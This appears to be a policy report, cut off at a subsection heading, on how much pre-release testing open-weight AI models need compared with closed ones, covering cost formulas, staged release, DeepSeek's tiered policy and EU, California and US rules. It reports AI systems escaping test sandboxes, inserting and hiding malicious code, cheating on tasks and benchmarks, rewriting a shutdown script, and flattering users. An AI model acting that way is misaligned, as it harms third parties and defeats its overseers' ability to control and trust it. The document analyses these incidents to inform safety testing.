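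MacCarthy argues that Meta should test version 1.2 as rigorously as 1.1, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make it any less likely to run out of control. Some people object, fairly, that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. But that objection doesn't apply to tests of what the model can do, or of how it behaves for the many users who will never modify it.

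### The Muse Spark testing incident

During a cybersecurity test, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got out of its test environment and altered another company's internal systems. Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test, had misconfigured the environment, which gave the model internet access. Meta opened the model to developers on 9 July and disclosed the incident on 5 August.

Customers therefore used the model for almost four weeks without knowing about a serious event in its testing. MacCarthy does not report when the incident happened or when Meta learned of it, so Meta may have known for less time than that. If Meta knew before 9 July, it should have included the incident in the launch documents. The July documentation could have listed every test and still omitted the incident.

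The incident also suggests that deeper testing can be riskier. A multiple-choice test about hacking would have been harmless but much less informative. To learn how well a model can hack, testers have to give it tools, time and few restrictions, and a mistake in the set-up does the most damage under those conditions.

The people who built the environment were partly at fault. How much of the fault lay with the model depends on whether it could have detected that it had left the exercise. Evaluation awareness might make such accidents worse, because a model that assumes every target is part of a test may attack a real company without recognizing the harm.

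Closed and open-weight models have both caused this kind of trouble. MacCarthy mentions a UK AI Security Institute report that an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and then to hide what it had done. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

A late disclosure is more useful for a closed model than for an open-weight one. In August, Meta could still restrict or withdraw Muse Spark 1.1. It could not have done so if it had published the weights in July. An open-weight developer therefore has a stronger reason to finish both its tests and its investigation of everything that went wrong in them before it publishes the weights.

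### Gray Swan's measure of cheating

Companies publish model cards for products they sell, so it helps to compare the cards with a measure that none of those companies controls. In early December the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, which used 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
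|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates measure how models behave, not how thoroughly their developers tested them. Still, a developer that looks hard for cheating has a better chance of reducing it before release. OpenAI and Anthropic shared the best grade for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's July index, and their models cheated least. xAI had a much lower grade, and its model cheated in half of all runs.

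Google is an exception to this pattern. It had the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, yet one of its models cheated almost eight times as often as another. Both models are closed and come from the same company, so neither release model nor nationality can explain the gap. One of the two is an earlier-generation model from Flash, Google's faster and cheaper line. A developer's best-documented model may be a poor guide to its cheaper ones, which often have more users. OpenAI's reporting is similarly uneven. It covered the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix that it added to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September.

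GPT-6.2 Astra's very low rate fits OpenAI's finding that the model took few improper actions, but a model that is good at recognising tests would probably have a low rate too. Gray Swan's scenarios have the advantage that OpenAI did not write them, but a model can also recognise an outsider's test. The high rates are easier to trust, because a model is unlikely to cheat more when it detects a test.

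All five of these models are hosted services, so their rates cannot show whether open-weight models cheat more or less. Gray Swan could easily make that comparison, since it would not need Moonshot's permission to run its scenarios on Kimi K3.1 Pro. The results would stay valid for as long as people used those weights, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it the day after a test. The results would not cover modified copies of the model, which could behave quite differently.

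## How much more testing does an irreversible release justify?

Developers should test a model for longer if they can't take it back, but not in proportion to the extra harm a mistake would do. In the simple calculation below, a mistake that would do ten times as much harm justifies about three more weeks of testing. This assumes that the tests can find the fault. If they can't, extra testing doesn't help, and the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights at all.

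### Why companies release software before it is finished

Software companies often sell products with faults and patch them later. Arora, Caulkins and Telang's *Research Note—Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) offers an economic theory of why this is profitable. A patch costs about the same to write whether a thousand people use the product or a million, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a carmaker that discovers a bad brake has to repair every car. With comparable costs, a software monopolist therefore releases a product with more faults than a maker of physical goods would, and spends more on support afterwards.

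The three economists also found that a software monopolist still releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because the company keeps only part of what customers gain from having the product sooner. Selling first and fixing later can therefore be efficient as well as profitable.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), an earlier version of the paper, adds a second, competing company to the market. The company with the more valuable product then enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and receive better support.

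The argument for releasing early and patching later works best when the people harmed are customers. Someone who loses a document to a bug may refuse to buy the next version, which gives the seller a reason to prevent such losses. But the victim of a cyberattack planned with an AI model may never have paid the model's developer anything. The argument also requires a patch to reach nearly everyone before most of the harm occurs, which won't happen if the people misusing a model choose to keep the old copy.

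*Research Note—Patching the Cloud* (2015) compares a vendor that runs software on its own servers with one whose customers run it themselves, a difference much like that between closed and open-weight developers. The first vendor maximizes its profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them, even though it bears more of the cost of faults.

The documentation reviewed earlier suggests that the leading closed AI developers test more before release than open-weight developers, since they report far more tests. These incentives alone would lead them to test less. Concern for their reputation and pressure from corporate customers and regulators may outweigh the incentive to hurry. Open-weight developers may also face so few consequences from the harm their models do that being unable to patch a released model hardly worries them.

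### The value of waiting before a permanent choice

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be. The owner can put off building but can't restore the area afterwards. Comparing only the expected costs and benefits makes building look too attractive, because it ignores the value of deciding later with better information. Even an owner who doesn't mind risk should therefore lean towards waiting.

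To apply this to AI, suppose releasing a model is worth 60 and there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous fault. A month of testing would certainly reveal any such fault, but the delay would reduce the value of the release to 55. If the model is open-weight, the fault does 500 of damage. If the model is hosted, the developer withdraws it after 20 of damage and loses the benefit of the release.

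| | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 60 − (10% × 500) = 10 | 90% × 55 = 49.5 |
| Hosted model | (90% × 60) − (10% × 20) = 52 | 90% × 55 = 49.5 |

Testing the open-weight model first is worth almost five times as much as releasing it at once, although immediate release, with a value of 10, looks acceptable on its own. For the hosted model, the month of testing isn't quite worth the delay.

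Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something in the meantime and is willing to act on it. A developer that will publish on a fixed date whatever the tests find gains only time to prepare. Some facts about a model also emerge only when many people use it, so delaying release won't reveal them.

### A formula for testing time

In 1980 Kazuhira Okumoto and Amrit Goel worked out when a company should stop testing software and release it. Nagaraju and Fiondella describe the method in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. It assumes that testers find faults quickly at first and then more slowly, as fewer remain. It balances the cost of further testing against the extra cost of fixing a fault after release.

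A simpler version, for a single serious defect in an AI model, needs four quantities:

- c is the cost of each day of testing, including the cost of the delay.
- p is the chance that the model has a serious defect when testing starts.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which tests find the defect. A rate of 0.1 means that each day of testing has roughly a 10% chance of finding a defect that is still there.
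- L is the loss if the developer releases the model with the defect.

If the defect exists, the chance that testers still haven't found it after t days is exp(−λt), which shrinks by the same proportion every day. The total expected cost is therefore:

ct + pL·exp(−λt)

Another day of testing is worthwhile while it reduces the expected loss by more than c. The developer should stop when the two are equal, which happens when λpL·exp(−λt) = c. Solving for t gives the best testing time:

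t* = ln(λpL/c)/λ

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If λpL is less than c, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best testing time is zero. The calculation assumes the developer can fix anything the tests find at no extra cost. Okumoto and Goel's formula has the same form, with the expected number of faults in place of p.

Suppose λ is 0.1, p is 0.3 and c is 1, so that L is measured in days of delay.

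| Loss from a missed defect (L) | Best testing time | Chance of releasing the defect | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 days | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 34 days | 1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 57 days | 0.1% | 10 |

Each tenfold increase in the loss adds 23 days of testing, because every 23 days cuts the chance of missing the defect to a tenth. The remaining expected loss is 10 in every row, because at that point another day of testing would reduce it by about 1, which is what the day costs.

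#### More frequent releases

The same formula can compare one release a year with twelve smaller ones. Suppose L is 1,000 and each monthly update has a twelfth of the yearly version's chance of a serious defect, or 2.5%. If a day of testing still costs 1, the best testing time for each update is about 9 days. The developer then spends about 110 days a year on testing instead of 34, but the expected loss remaining after testing rises from 10 to 120 a year, because each of the twelve releases leaves 10.

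If testing and delaying a smaller update also costs a twelfth as much, the best time returns to 34 days and the yearly loss to 10. Since 34 days is longer than a month, the developer would have to test several versions at once, as Mozilla did with Firefox. A fast schedule does the least damage when delaying each update costs little and the tests can overlap.

### What a rollback is worth

Casper and colleagues recount that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged self-harm. The rollback couldn't undo the harm already done, but it prevented further harm.

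In the formula, a rollback reduces L. Suppose a fault does 10 units of harm a day. If the developer withdraws the model after 10 days, the loss is 100. If people go on using published weights for 100 days, the loss is 1,000. The first two rows of the table show these cases. In this example, the irreversible release justifies 23 more days of testing.

The first copies of published weights spread too fast for a developer to undo the release. *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录* (李, 2026) reported that nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 half an hour before its weights appeared.

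The harm can also continue long after it is widely known. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

#### Faults that a rollback does not contain

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because people noticed the fault. But a fault that helps one careful attacker, who won't report it, may stay in a closed model for months. Unless the developer's own monitoring catches the attacker, L is then nearly as large for the closed model as for the open-weight one, and both need the longer test.

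Open-weight models can also develop faults after release. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for harmless purposes, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change. Even perfect testing by the original developer could have missed the problem, because the fine-tuning introduced it later.

### When the tests cannot find the fault

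How quickly tests find a defect matters as much as how long they run. In the next table, the loss stays at 1,000 and only λ changes.

| Detection rate (λ) | Best testing time | Expected loss that remains | Total cost, including testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 days | 3 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 34 days | 10 | 44 |
| 0.03 | 73 days | 33 | 107 |
| 0.01 | 110 days | 100 | 210 |
| 0.003 | None | 300 | 300 |

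As tests get worse, the best testing time first rises and then drops to zero. In the last row, a day of testing costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by only 0.9, so testing isn't worth starting, even though the expected loss of 300 is the highest in the table.

The formula only gives the length of testing for a model the developer will release anyway. To decide whether to release it, the developer has to compare the total cost with the benefit. If publishing the weights is worth 150, the release makes sense only in the first three rows.

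Tests may be good at finding some defects and unable to find others. Suppose a developer's tests find nothing in 34 days. If the tests could detect every serious defect at a rate of 0.1 per day, the chance that the model still had one would be 1.4%. If half of all serious defects were undetectable by these tests, the chance would be 18%, and doubling the testing time would barely reduce it.

Evaluation awareness and future fine-tuning methods can both hide dangers in this way. Building a new kind of test would help more with evaluation awareness than repeating the old ones. But no test before release can fully address future fine-tuning methods, so an open-weight developer has to decide before release whether it can accept that risk.

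### Guessing the chance and size of a disaster

A developer knows roughly what a day of delay costs. It can estimate λ by planting a known fault in a copy of the model and timing how long testers take to find it, though they may find planted faults more easily than natural ones. It has no similar way to estimate p or L when the feared event has never happened.

Underestimating L adds more to the total cost than overestimating it. Suppose the true loss is 1,000 but the developer believes it is 100 and tests for 11 days. The total cost is 111, which is 67 more than the minimum of 44. If the true loss is 100 but the developer believes it is 1,000, it tests for 34 days. The total cost is then 35, which is 14 more than the minimum of 21. A developer that is unsure of L should therefore test for longer than its best guess implies.

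Even a small chance of a very large loss justifies much more testing. Suppose a missed defect would probably cause a loss of 100 but has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100,000. The expected loss is then about 1,100, and the best testing time rises from 11 days to 35. Most of the argument about how long to test is about whether that 1% is realistic.

#### A test of the formula on real software

Nagaraju and Fiondella checked Okumoto and Goel's formula against a record of 397 software faults. They assumed that fixing a fault cost $100 during testing and $15,000 after release, and they updated the recommended release date as faults came in. Releasing the first time the formula allowed it would have cost 21% more than releasing on the best possible date. Testing for about two-thirds longer would have cut the extra cost to 0.3%.

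They also assumed that there were only 397 faults, which they acknowledge is unlikely. Any undiscovered faults would have made the early release look worse. These testers could estimate the trend from hundreds of faults, but an AI developer looking for one catastrophic fault has hardly any data, so it has even less reason to stop at the first reassuring result.

#### Who pays for the mistake

A company may also count only the losses it would bear itself. Suppose a closed developer would bear half of a loss of 100, through lost customers and lawsuits, and an open-weight developer would bear 2% of a loss of 1,000. The most profitable testing time is then 4 days for the closed developer and zero for the open-weight developer. The best times for society are still 11 days for the closed release and 34 for the open-weight one. If each developer follows its own interest, the open-weight release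 gets less testing than the closed one even though it needs more.

This could help explain why open-weight developers report so few tests, but nobody has measured how much of the harm either kind of developer expects to pay for.

### Staged release as further testing

Hosting a model before publishing its weights can work as further testing. It also lowers c, the cost of a day's delay, because customers can use the model while they wait for the weights. If hosting halves c, the best testing time for a loss of 1,000 rises from 34 days to 41.

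#### What happened between the two Kimi releases

Moonshot opened its last two large models to users before releasing their weights. It opened Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), although other reports give 17 July. The weights followed on 27 July, about 11 days later. The gap was 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

At a detection rate of 0.1, 11 days of testing would find two-thirds of the defects that tests can find. But Moonshot's announcements don't describe either gap as a period of safety testing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* mentions work with open-source maintainers and the companies that would host K3 to settle technical details and make the rollout reliable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the release date for the weights but no reason for it.

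The Chinese-language announcement that accompanied K3's weights, 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, summarises the technical report. It mentions results from nearly 20 in-house evaluation sets but no safety tests, though the full report may contain some.

Moonshot published its test results for K3.1 Pro's hacking ability on 23 October, the day the hosted version launched, so it must have run the tests before the gap.

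Outsiders made some use of the gap before K3's weights came out. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published their findings in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the model. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

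This information was useful and timely, but it isn't clear that it could have changed anything. Moonshot had announced the release date for the weights before the assessment came out, and it kept to it. The company may or may not have been ready to cancel the release if the agencies had found something alarming. By Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, the delay had value as a safety measure only if Moonshot was ready to cancel.

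K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Its weights were already public by then. A gap of five or six weeks might have given Moonshot the chance to correct this behaviour before releasing them.

A longer gap would have been expensive for Moonshot. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines. Every day of delay therefore kept away customers Moonshot couldn't serve itself. If each day of delay costs three times as much, the best testing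 time for a loss of 1,000 falls from 34 days to 23.

#### Making the hosted period more informative

A developer would learn more about later misuse from a hosted period if customers could modify the model. Casper and colleagues suggest offering fine-tuning through an API as an intermediate step. The developer would place few limits on the training data so that it could watch realistic attempts at misuse, which people would have little reason to disguise. This would be risky with a very dangerous model, but the developer could still shut the service down.

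They also discuss splitting a model between the user's computer and the developer's server. The user could examine and modify some of the weights but couldn't run the model without the server. The two parts have to exchange data constantly, which makes the model slower. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the part on the server, though nobody yet knows how hard that would be for a large model.

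A developer could also publish encrypted weights that users can run only if the developer prepares each request. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. For now, a hosted service with fine-tuning is the only one of these options that a developer of large models could easily use.

### Objections to stricter testing of open weights

#### Existing models may already do the damage

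If marginal risk is the right standard, L should include only the harm that a release adds. Reducing L tenfold shortens the best testing time by 23 days.

Moonshot used a version of this argument when it removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data. Constantin reports that the company did not want the open release to extend what freely available models could do. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's in-house hacking test. The released K3.1 Pro scored below that, while a version trained with the cyberattack material scored above it.

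By this measure, the release added little to what attackers could already do, provided they can't cheaply train the missing skill back in. The objection is sound for that kind of misuse, but it doesn't cover faults that affect a model's own users, such as encouraging self-harm, because the existence of other bad models doesn't protect those users.

#### Openness has benefits that testing delays

Published weights help researchers and give users more control. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. According to 李, Moonshot says open weights lower the cost of access and give people more privacy and ownership of their data. In July 2026, NVIDIA, Perplexity AI and other technology companies signed an open letter claiming that open weights also benefit security and innovation.

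The size of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and relied on related evidence, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run.

Most of these benefits would remain if developers tested for a few more weeks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's. If it had delayed both by 23 days, each would still have been its newest downloadable model for just as long, but its users would always have been 23 days further behind. The delay would have hurt users, especially people defending computer networks against attackers who already have better models, but much less than never publishing the weights, which is the alternative that supporters of openness often have in mind.

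Supporters can also point out that by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, although many developers had published them with little visible testing. This is evidence that the risk from those models was low, but it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. Even 300 comparable releases without a catastrophe would be consistent with a 1% chance for each one. If the loss were 100,000, a 1% chance would justify 46 days of testing. Later models are also more capable, so the record of earlier ones becomes weaker evidence each year.

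#### Closed models can do permanent harm too

Withdrawing a closed model doesn't undo an attack it has already helped with or bring back someone who died after following its advice. Closed models can also do damage before release, as when Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test. Since the most capable models are closed, some of their faults may do more harm than any open-weight model could.

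Thieves could also make a closed model much like an open-weight one by copying its weights. Suppose a fault would cause a loss of 100 while the developer controls the model and 1,000 once others have it. A 10% chance of theft raises the expected loss for a closed model to 190 and its best testing time from 11 days to 17. The best testing time for an open-weight model is still about 17 days longer, so the risk of theft doesn't justify testing open-weight models for less time.

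## Do company policies and laws require more testing before weights are published?

A few AI companies have committed to extra tests before they publish a model's weights, but the law hardly distinguishes between open-weight and closed models. The EU and California base their requirements mainly on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The US government's voluntary review reportedly excludes open-weight models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek addressed the question most directly in a policy published on 3 December 2026.

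### How DeepSeek decides whether to publish weights

DeepSeek offers its models through its own website and API, and also publishes weights under a licence that allows almost any use. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company now approves the two kinds of release separately, so a model cleared for its website is not automatically cleared for download.

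DeepSeek's published document is a 12-page summary of an internal policy. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, nearly the same list as the European Commission's Code of Practice. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) explains that in each area, DeepSeek's testers ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel reduce the risk enough.

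The answer to the third question can differ between channels, because filters on DeepSeek's servers protect only the hosted service. DeepSeek's second question distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This is less useful for open weights, because someone who downloads them can train the model to have that tendency.

#### The three tiers

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed models available to outsiders through an API. It compares them separately in each risk area because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the most dangerous one available in biology. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting tiers.

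| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

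A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it after safeguards. Staff record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the release would add to existing risk, both alone and combined with earlier releases. At L2, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that keep working after people download the model. If the remaining risk is still too high, it can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

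DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the members come from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that they invite outside experts when they see a need. DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that manage releases.

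#### Tests without safeguards

DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate in all four areas with its server-side filters switched off, which is how a downloaded model runs. It had commissioned Concordia AI, the safety organisation that worked with Z.AI on its framework, to evaluate a version of DeepSeek V4. In one recent test, the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them.

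However, the model is still trained to refuse requests when the filters are off. As 刘 describes the test, it removes only the safeguards in the service around the model, so it is much milder than the worst-case fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. DeepSeek's test therefore shows how the downloaded model would respond to a careless user, but doesn't show what a determined attacker could modify it to do.

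### A worked case: Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek applies the tiers only to its own models, but Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro are a convenient way to see how they would work. On Moonshot's in-house hacking test, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% after Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data, and 90.5% with the material left in. Suppose that V4.1-Flash was the strongest open-weight model at hacking, that the best closed model would score 95%, and that this one test settled the matter. (In practice DeepSeek would use several.)

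The version with 81% is L1 for hacking. If it is also L1 in the other three areas, the company can publish the weights after an ordinary evaluation.

The version with 90.5% is L2, so the company has to do a red-line analysis. Its testers might find that the model can break into small, poorly defended networks by itself but fails against well-defended ones. The committee would have to decide whether that crosses the red line, and whether to host the model for a while before publishing the weights. If the best closed model had scored only 90%, the same version would be L3, and the company would have to keep the weights private unless it could document a safety margin, even if the model was harmless in every other area.

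Removing the training material moves the model from L2 to L1, which exempts it from the red-line analysis. That is reasonable if the skill is gone. But if an attacker can restore it with a few days of cheap training, people will soon be using an L2 model that passed only an L1 review. DeepSeek could close this gap by setting the tier after a worst-case fine-tuning test.

### What happens as the reference models improve

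The ceiling for L1 rises whenever a company publishes a stronger open-weight model. If open-weight models stay about three months behind closed ones, a model slightly weaker than today's L3 could be L1 by about March, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

DeepSeek's red lines could in principle stop this drift, because they limit a model's total risk rather than the difference between one model and another. But DeepSeek's analysis applies them only from L2. Models can keep getting more dangerous within L1 without DeepSeek having to compare them with a red line, as long as another company has already published something stronger.

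In DeepSeek's defence, holding back a model weaker than one people can already download would protect hardly anyone. Still, a red-line analysis of a few L1 models a year would take few resources, and it would show whether the whole field had gradually crossed a limit that DeepSeek once thought it unacceptable to cross.

The boundary between L2 and L3 depends on closed models that outsiders can use, so the stronger models that American companies keep for internal use do not count. If all the leading closed developers paused their public releases, the boundary would stay where it was while DeepSeek's own models improved. DeepSeek would then reach L3 sooner and have to keep more of its weights private, unless it changed the policy.

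#### Expert judgement

ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and that it has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. There are good reasons to avoid fixed limits, since models outgrow tests quickly and a developer can train a model to stay just under a published limit. OpenAI didn't publish its thresholds for gpt-oss either.

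Nobody outside DeepSeek will know if the committee accepts a smaller margin next year than it does now. Most committee members also work for teams that have other reasons to want a release. 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify the margin at all, and 刘 doubts that any company will reliably keep such promises when they conflict with its commercial interests.

Outsiders will find it easier to check whether DeepSeek keeps its reporting promises. Every new model card should confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including those from outside testers) and explain the decision to release. The Future of Life Institute found no biological or hacking tests in the documents for DeepSeek V4, so the next card will quickly show whether the policy has changed anything.

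### What other companies have committed to

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tells testers to match their effort to the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI followed this guidance for gpt-oss. The framework also requires strong safeguards before the company releases any model at its High level. Most safeguards stop being effective once people can download the weights, so this requirement comes close to a ban on publishing the weights of such a model, although OpenAI does not describe it as one. As with DeepSeek's tiers, a less careful competitor can lower the standard. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise much.

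The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discusses model weights mainly in terms of preventing theft. The company recommends stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities, because someone who steals the weights could remove the safeguards. The same reasoning applies to weights that a company publishes. It implies that a model that needs protection from foreign intelligence services should not have its weights published, though Google does not say this explicitly.

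Meta bases its decisions on the risk that remains after safeguards. Under its first framework, from February 2025, the company does not release a high-risk model until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, and it stops development if the risk is critical. These rules apply to both open and closed models, but a model that qualifies for release as a hosted service, as Muse Spark did, may not qualify for release with open weights.

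ChinaTechNews repeats a claim that DeepSeek's policy is China's first on frontier risk written specifically for open weights. If that is right, neither Moonshot nor Alibaba has an equivalent. Z.AI was arguably earlier, since it co-wrote a framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI, though that document recommends practices to developers in general. A company can take precautions without a published policy, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but it can also drop them for the next model without breaking a promise.

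Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Company policies cannot solve this problem because a company that doesn't want to follow a policy can choose not to write one.

### The EU: the same duties for the largest open models

The EU's AI Act requires developers to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It waives this requirement for developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its architecture and use.

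This relief does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must then evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties are the same for open-weight and closed models.

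The Act requires developers to tell the Commission within two weeks once they know that a model will cross the threshold, which they can often predict before training ends. Its preamble says that early notice is especially valuable for models that developers plan to release openly, because it may be harder to take the necessary measures after the release. The rule gives regulators a chance to ask questions before then, but it does not require any extra testing.

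#### Testing time and reused results in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice recommends 20 business days for most evaluations of both open and closed models, but this is not a waiting period before release.

The Code comes closer to addressing irreversibility in its rules on safeguards, under which developers should choose safeguards that suit the way they will release the model and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. This is very hard to achieve for an open-weight model, since no developer has yet shown convincingly that its safeguards survive tampering. Taken literally, the rule would keep a company from publishing any model that is acceptable only because of its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that the Code encourages more work on safeguards, documentation and warnings to users before an open release, because misuse is hard to monitor afterwards.

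Under the Code, a developer can do less testing if its new model is similar to one already known to be safe. The older model must normally have gone through a full assessment, and the developer must know it well. The new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant quick benchmarks, create new ways for the harm to happen, or differ in any other way that would probably raise the risk.

Because the comparison is with a fully assessed model, small updates can't add up to a large untested change. The Code also lists how a developer releases a model as a source of risk, so a company that had tested a hosted model would probably have to do more work before publishing the weights, even if it had not changed them.

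#### Who follows the Code

Mistral, the main European developer of open-weight models, had reportedly committed to the Code by July 2025. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found no published tests of Mistral Large 3 for biological or hacking risks. Mistral may have kept its commitment, because the Code allows companies to give the details only to the EU's AI Office, and its safety rules apply only to models with systemic risk. But people who download a European model may learn little about its safety testing from knowing that its developer signed.

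Meta refused to sign. It still has to obey the Act, but can choose another way to show that it does.

### California: publish what you did

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with disclosure. It applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

Any such developer must publish a short report before or when it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model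 helps with a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack largely by itself.

These large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about the risks.

Publishing weights counts as a release under SB 53, because the law's definition covers giving outsiders a model to copy or modify. But the law does not require more testing for open-weight releases, or any particular test for any release. A company could comply by writing a modest framework and following it exactly. In practice, the law affects honesty about testing. A large developer that promises a fine-tuning test before every open-weight release, skips it and hides this now breaks the law as well as its own policy.

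The exemption for companies with lower revenue has little to do with how dangerous their models are. A start-up that gives away a very capable model may earn far less than $500 million, and it would then have to publish only the short report.

The computing thresholds can miss important models too. According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a typical 40% of the chip's top speed, that is roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. Neither threshold would have required the testing OpenAI did on gpt-oss, which is the most thorough published for any open-weight model.

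### The US federal review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The head of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

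BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14. Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, close to the figure in the European Code. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can offer fewer or none. The review also covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

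The scheme may be less voluntary than it sounds. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues find no penalty for staying out, but think that doing so may put companies at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to other developers' models. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reports that Jessica Ji of CSET thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a model as a security risk. The government had already made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 in June.

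#### Are open-weight models excluded?

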